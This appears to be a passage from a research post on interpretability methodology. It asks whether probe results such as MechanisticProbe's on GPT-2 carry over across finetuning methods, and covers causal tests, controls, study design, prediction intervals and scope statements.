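| Claim | Test it requires |
|---|---|
| Refitted probe scores are similar across settings | Refit the probe on each model, correct for that model's own control baseline, and check that the differences lie within a margin fixed in advance |
| A frozen probe predicts correctly | Apply the probe unchanged to the other models and compare its output, including its threshold, with known labels |
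| The same heads are causally needed | Find the heads in one model, then remove or patch the same heads in the others |
| The mechanism will appear in a new setting | Predict the probe scores and the result of the causal test before training a model in that setting |

Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing those above it. For instance, a frozen probe can fail because finetuning has shifted its scores past the threshold, even if the model still depends on the same heads.

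Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, offer another way to match claims to evidence, using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. From lowest to highest, the rungs ask whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing it would have altered the outcome in a particular case. Evidence for one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. The first two claims in the table are on the lowest rung, while the third needs an intervention. The fourth also raises the question of whether an effect found in one setting carries over to another, which is called transport.

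In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without implying causation.

The pruning test on GPT-2 shows how this can happen. Hou and colleagues infer a "causal relationship between our probing scores and LM performance" from it, but they intervened on heads, not on probe scores. Removing a head could lower both the score and the accuracy without either causing the other.

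The third claim also needs two controls, one that removes another task's circuit and one that removes random components of the same capacity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that removing one task's circuit harmed performance on another task about as much as removing that other task's own circuit. The circuits overlapped heavily, mostly because they used the same MLP layers. Removing the shared components still caused a much larger loss than removing a random set of the same capacity.

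If removing 14 size-sensitive heads lowered a finetuned GPT-2's accuracy from 99% to 40%, while removing 14 random heads lowered it to 90%, the chosen heads would clearly matter more than average. But if removing them also ruins the model's predictions of ordinary text, they may do something that every task requires. A large loss on the number task and a small loss on text would be evidence that the heads are specific to the number task. This control only makes sense if the finetuned model can still predict text before the heads are removed.

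### A study of the number task

The same task would suit a study that tests all four claims. Researchers could vary four factors:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Parameters updated | All, attention, MLPs, biases, LoRA on attention, LoRA on MLPs |
| Objective | Supervised finetuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Data | Random lists, random lists mixed with ordinary text, lists that always end with the answer |
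| Base model | GPT-2, Pythia-160M |

This gives 108 settings, or 324 training runs with three random seeds per setting. Each run would process only about 31 million number tokens if it trained for two epochs on Hou and colleagues' supervised training set of 980,000 lists. If 324 runs are still too many, 36 settings would be enough to estimate each factor's average effect, chosen so that every version of one factor appears equally often with every version of the others.

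Pretrained GPT-2 gets no lists right, so reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to reward at first. The models trained with reinforcement learning would need a short supervised stage first, and it would be sensible to give the DPO models the same one. For DPO, the preferred answer would be the second smallest number, and the rejected answer would be another number from the list. Every number would have to be a single token for both base models.

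The two base models have no matching heads, so researchers should test frozen probes within each base model separately. Activation probes have a similar problem. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, reports that the residual streams of models trained from different seeds are related by an apparently random rotation. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that the residual stream is comparatively stable across retrained models. Both findings could be right, because some measures of similarity ignore rotation. The 2026 paper also found that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, made attention heads more stable across random initialisations. Researchers should therefore keep weight decay constant or vary it deliberately.

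Once the models are trained, the study would have four parts.

1. **Match accuracy.** Researchers would save each model at several accuracies, such as 77%, 94% and 99%, and compare models saved at the same level. Szablewski and colleagues matched models on behaviour for the same reason. Models trained on lists that end with the answer may do well on such lists and badly on random ones, so researchers should report both accuracies.

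2. **Compute a control baseline for each model.** As in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, they would give every number a fixed random value, label the two numbers with the lowest values as useful, and refit the probe. They should also finetune some models to repeat the first number in the list. These models don't need to compare sizes, so the probe should find little more in them than in the base model.

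3. **Repeat the causal test in every model.** They would find the size-sensitive heads in one fully finetuned GPT-2 and remove the same heads from all the other GPT-2 models, with the two controls described above. In the Pythia models, they would have to find the heads afresh with the same entropy rule. To test the attention pattern separately from the values, they would also replace only the attention weights.

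4. **Hold out whole finetuning settings.** They would choose the number of neighbours, the thresholds and the margins using some settings, write down predictions for the rest, and only then look at the others.

Holding out lists tests whether the probe works on new lists in the same model, and holding out seeds tests whether it works on a new run of the same setting, but neither tests whether it works after a new kind of finetuning. The hardest test would be to hold out every model trained with reinforcement learning, or every model based on Pythia. For example, success after reinforcement learning of the MLPs would be less surprising if the researchers had already seen the probe work after reinforcement learning of the attention parameters.

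### Why four settings are too few

Suppose a probe scores 98, 97, 95 and 80 in four finetuning settings (these scores are invented). A 95% prediction interval gives a range for the score in a fifth setting:

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\; s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean score, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of settings. The factor $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution and is larger when there are few settings, because the standard deviation is then itself uncertain. The 1 under the root stands for the variation of the new setting, and the $1/n$ for the uncertainty of the mean. In this case $\bar{x} = 92.5$, $s = 8.43$ and $t_3 = 3.18$, so the interval is

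$$92.5 \pm 3.18 \times 8.43 \times 1.118 \approx 92.5 \pm 30.$$

A score of 65 in the fifth setting would not be surprising. If the researchers leave out the 80, the interval shrinks to 96.7 ± 7.6, but its lower end is then 89.1, so it excludes the score they left out.

With the same standard deviation, 10 settings would give an interval of ± 20 and 20 settings ± 18, but no number of settings would bring it below about ± 16.5. More seeds per setting make each setting's score more precise but don't raise $n$.

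The formula assumes that researchers drew the settings at random from all those the claim covers. In practice, they choose methods that are convenient and known to work, and nobody has a list of all finetuning settings to draw from. Trott notes a similar problem with models in general, which exist because of particular research or commercial interests and aren't a representative sample of possible models.

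The formula also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed. Probe scores cannot exceed 100, yet the first interval extends to 122.5. Scores may also cluster, with high scores where the model learned one procedure and low scores where it learned another. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which random variation between training runs produced such clusters of behaviour, each with its own internal mechanisms.

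Researchers can drop the second assumption by asking only whether the next setting will score lower than all the tested ones. If the settings are a random sample and no scores tie, the probability of this after $n$ tested settings is $1/(n+1)$, which is 20% after four settings and 5% after 19. Counting passes and failures is no more reassuring, because even if 53% of all settings would fail, four random ones would all pass about 5% of the time ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$).

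### Predicting which settings will break the probe

A good account of how the probe and the model work can replace some of this testing. Biderman and colleagues argue that an interpretability claim should predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change that. For MechanisticProbe on the number task with k = 2, researchers could make predictions like these:

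| Setting | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last layer's MLP is updated | Usefulness and height scores stay at GPT-2's pretrained values of 5.88 and 20.65 | No attention layer comes after that MLP |
| LoRA on the attention matrices, with enough rank to learn the task | Scores close to those of attention-only finetuning | Both methods change the same matrices |
| The training lists always end with the answer | Low scores on random lists | The model can repeat the last number without comparing sizes |
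| The model learns to write down the two smallest numbers before it answers | Low scores where the model gives its answer | It can copy the answer from its own text instead of the list |

The first prediction follows from the architecture if the test lists and the probe stay the same, so it needs no experiment. The others could be wrong, for example if a model goes back to the original list to check what it wrote.

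Correctly predicting a failure can be much stronger evidence than correctly predicting a success. If the probe works in 90% of settings, someone who doesn't understand it could predict success every time and be right 90% of the time. If they instead predicted failure in randomly chosen settings, they would be right 10% of the time, and two such predictions would both be right only 1% of the time.

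Such an account also reduces the number of settings to test. Suppose the account implies that it doesn't matter which parameters are updated or which objective is used, as long as the model learns the task and works out the answer at the last position. The 108 settings then fall into four groups, two for each base model, depending on whether the data force the model to compare sizes. Researchers could test a few settings from each group, choosing ones that differ as much as possible. If scores within a group differ by more than the margin, the account is wrong or incomplete.

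This is also the legitimate way to leave out the score of 80. If the researchers wrote down in advance that the probe would do badly in that setting, and why, they can treat the other three as a separate group. An explanation they think of afterwards should count for much less until it correctly predicts another low score.

A plausible account can still be wrong. Biderman and colleagues describe how studying neurons that respond to a single class of input once seemed a promising way to understand neural networks, but later work found that these neurons harmed performance and were left over from early training. An account of MechanisticProbe therefore also needs to be tested, particularly in settings where it predicts something that other accounts don't.

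### A scope statement and a check for one model

A paper that reports a probe result should state which finetuned models the claim covers. Biderman and colleagues mention a similar norm in language research, the Bender Rule, which asks authors to name the languages they studied. For Hou and colleagues' comparison, the statement could read:

MechanisticProbe was refitted to versions of GPT-2 finetuned with supervised learning to find the second smallest of 16 random numbers. Its scores were roughly the same whether training updated all parameters, only the attention parameters or only the MLPs, and these models were all at least 94% accurate. The scores were different for a model in which training updated only the biases, which was 77% accurate. The comparison did not include frozen probes, LoRA, preference training, reinforcement learning or other base models, and the pruning test covered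 only fully finetuned models. The probe may not work on models that write out intermediate steps.

Someone who has only one finetuned model to inspect doesn't need the full study. They can check that model directly with about 200 labelled examples:

1. Measure the model's accuracy, including on examples where likely shortcuts give the wrong answer.
2. Run the frozen probe on all the examples. A high coverage score can't replace this step, because it doesn't show whether finetuning erased the information.
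3. Refit the probe on half of the examples and test it on the other half, then do the same with the random-order control.
4. Take pairs of inputs with different answers and copy the attention weights that the probe reads from one input into the run on the other, leaving the values unchanged. Repeat this with the same number of random heads.

Suppose the answer in the number task is at position 3 in one list and position 9 in another. If the model relies on the attention pattern, copying the attention weights from the run on the second list into the run on the first should make the model more likely to output the number at position 9 of the first list.

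With 200 examples, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is precise enough to detect a serious failure. The results then determine how to use the probe:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Answer follows the copied attention | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Above control | Yes | Use the frozen probe on this model |
| Inaccurate | Above control | Yes | Use the refitted probe |
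| Either | Above control | No | Use the probe for prediction if it is accurate enough, but don't base a mechanism claim on it |
| Inaccurate | At control level | Either | Don't use the probe on this model |

In the third case, other heads may be compensating for the changed ones. Copying the attention weights for all heads in a layer at once would help rule that out.
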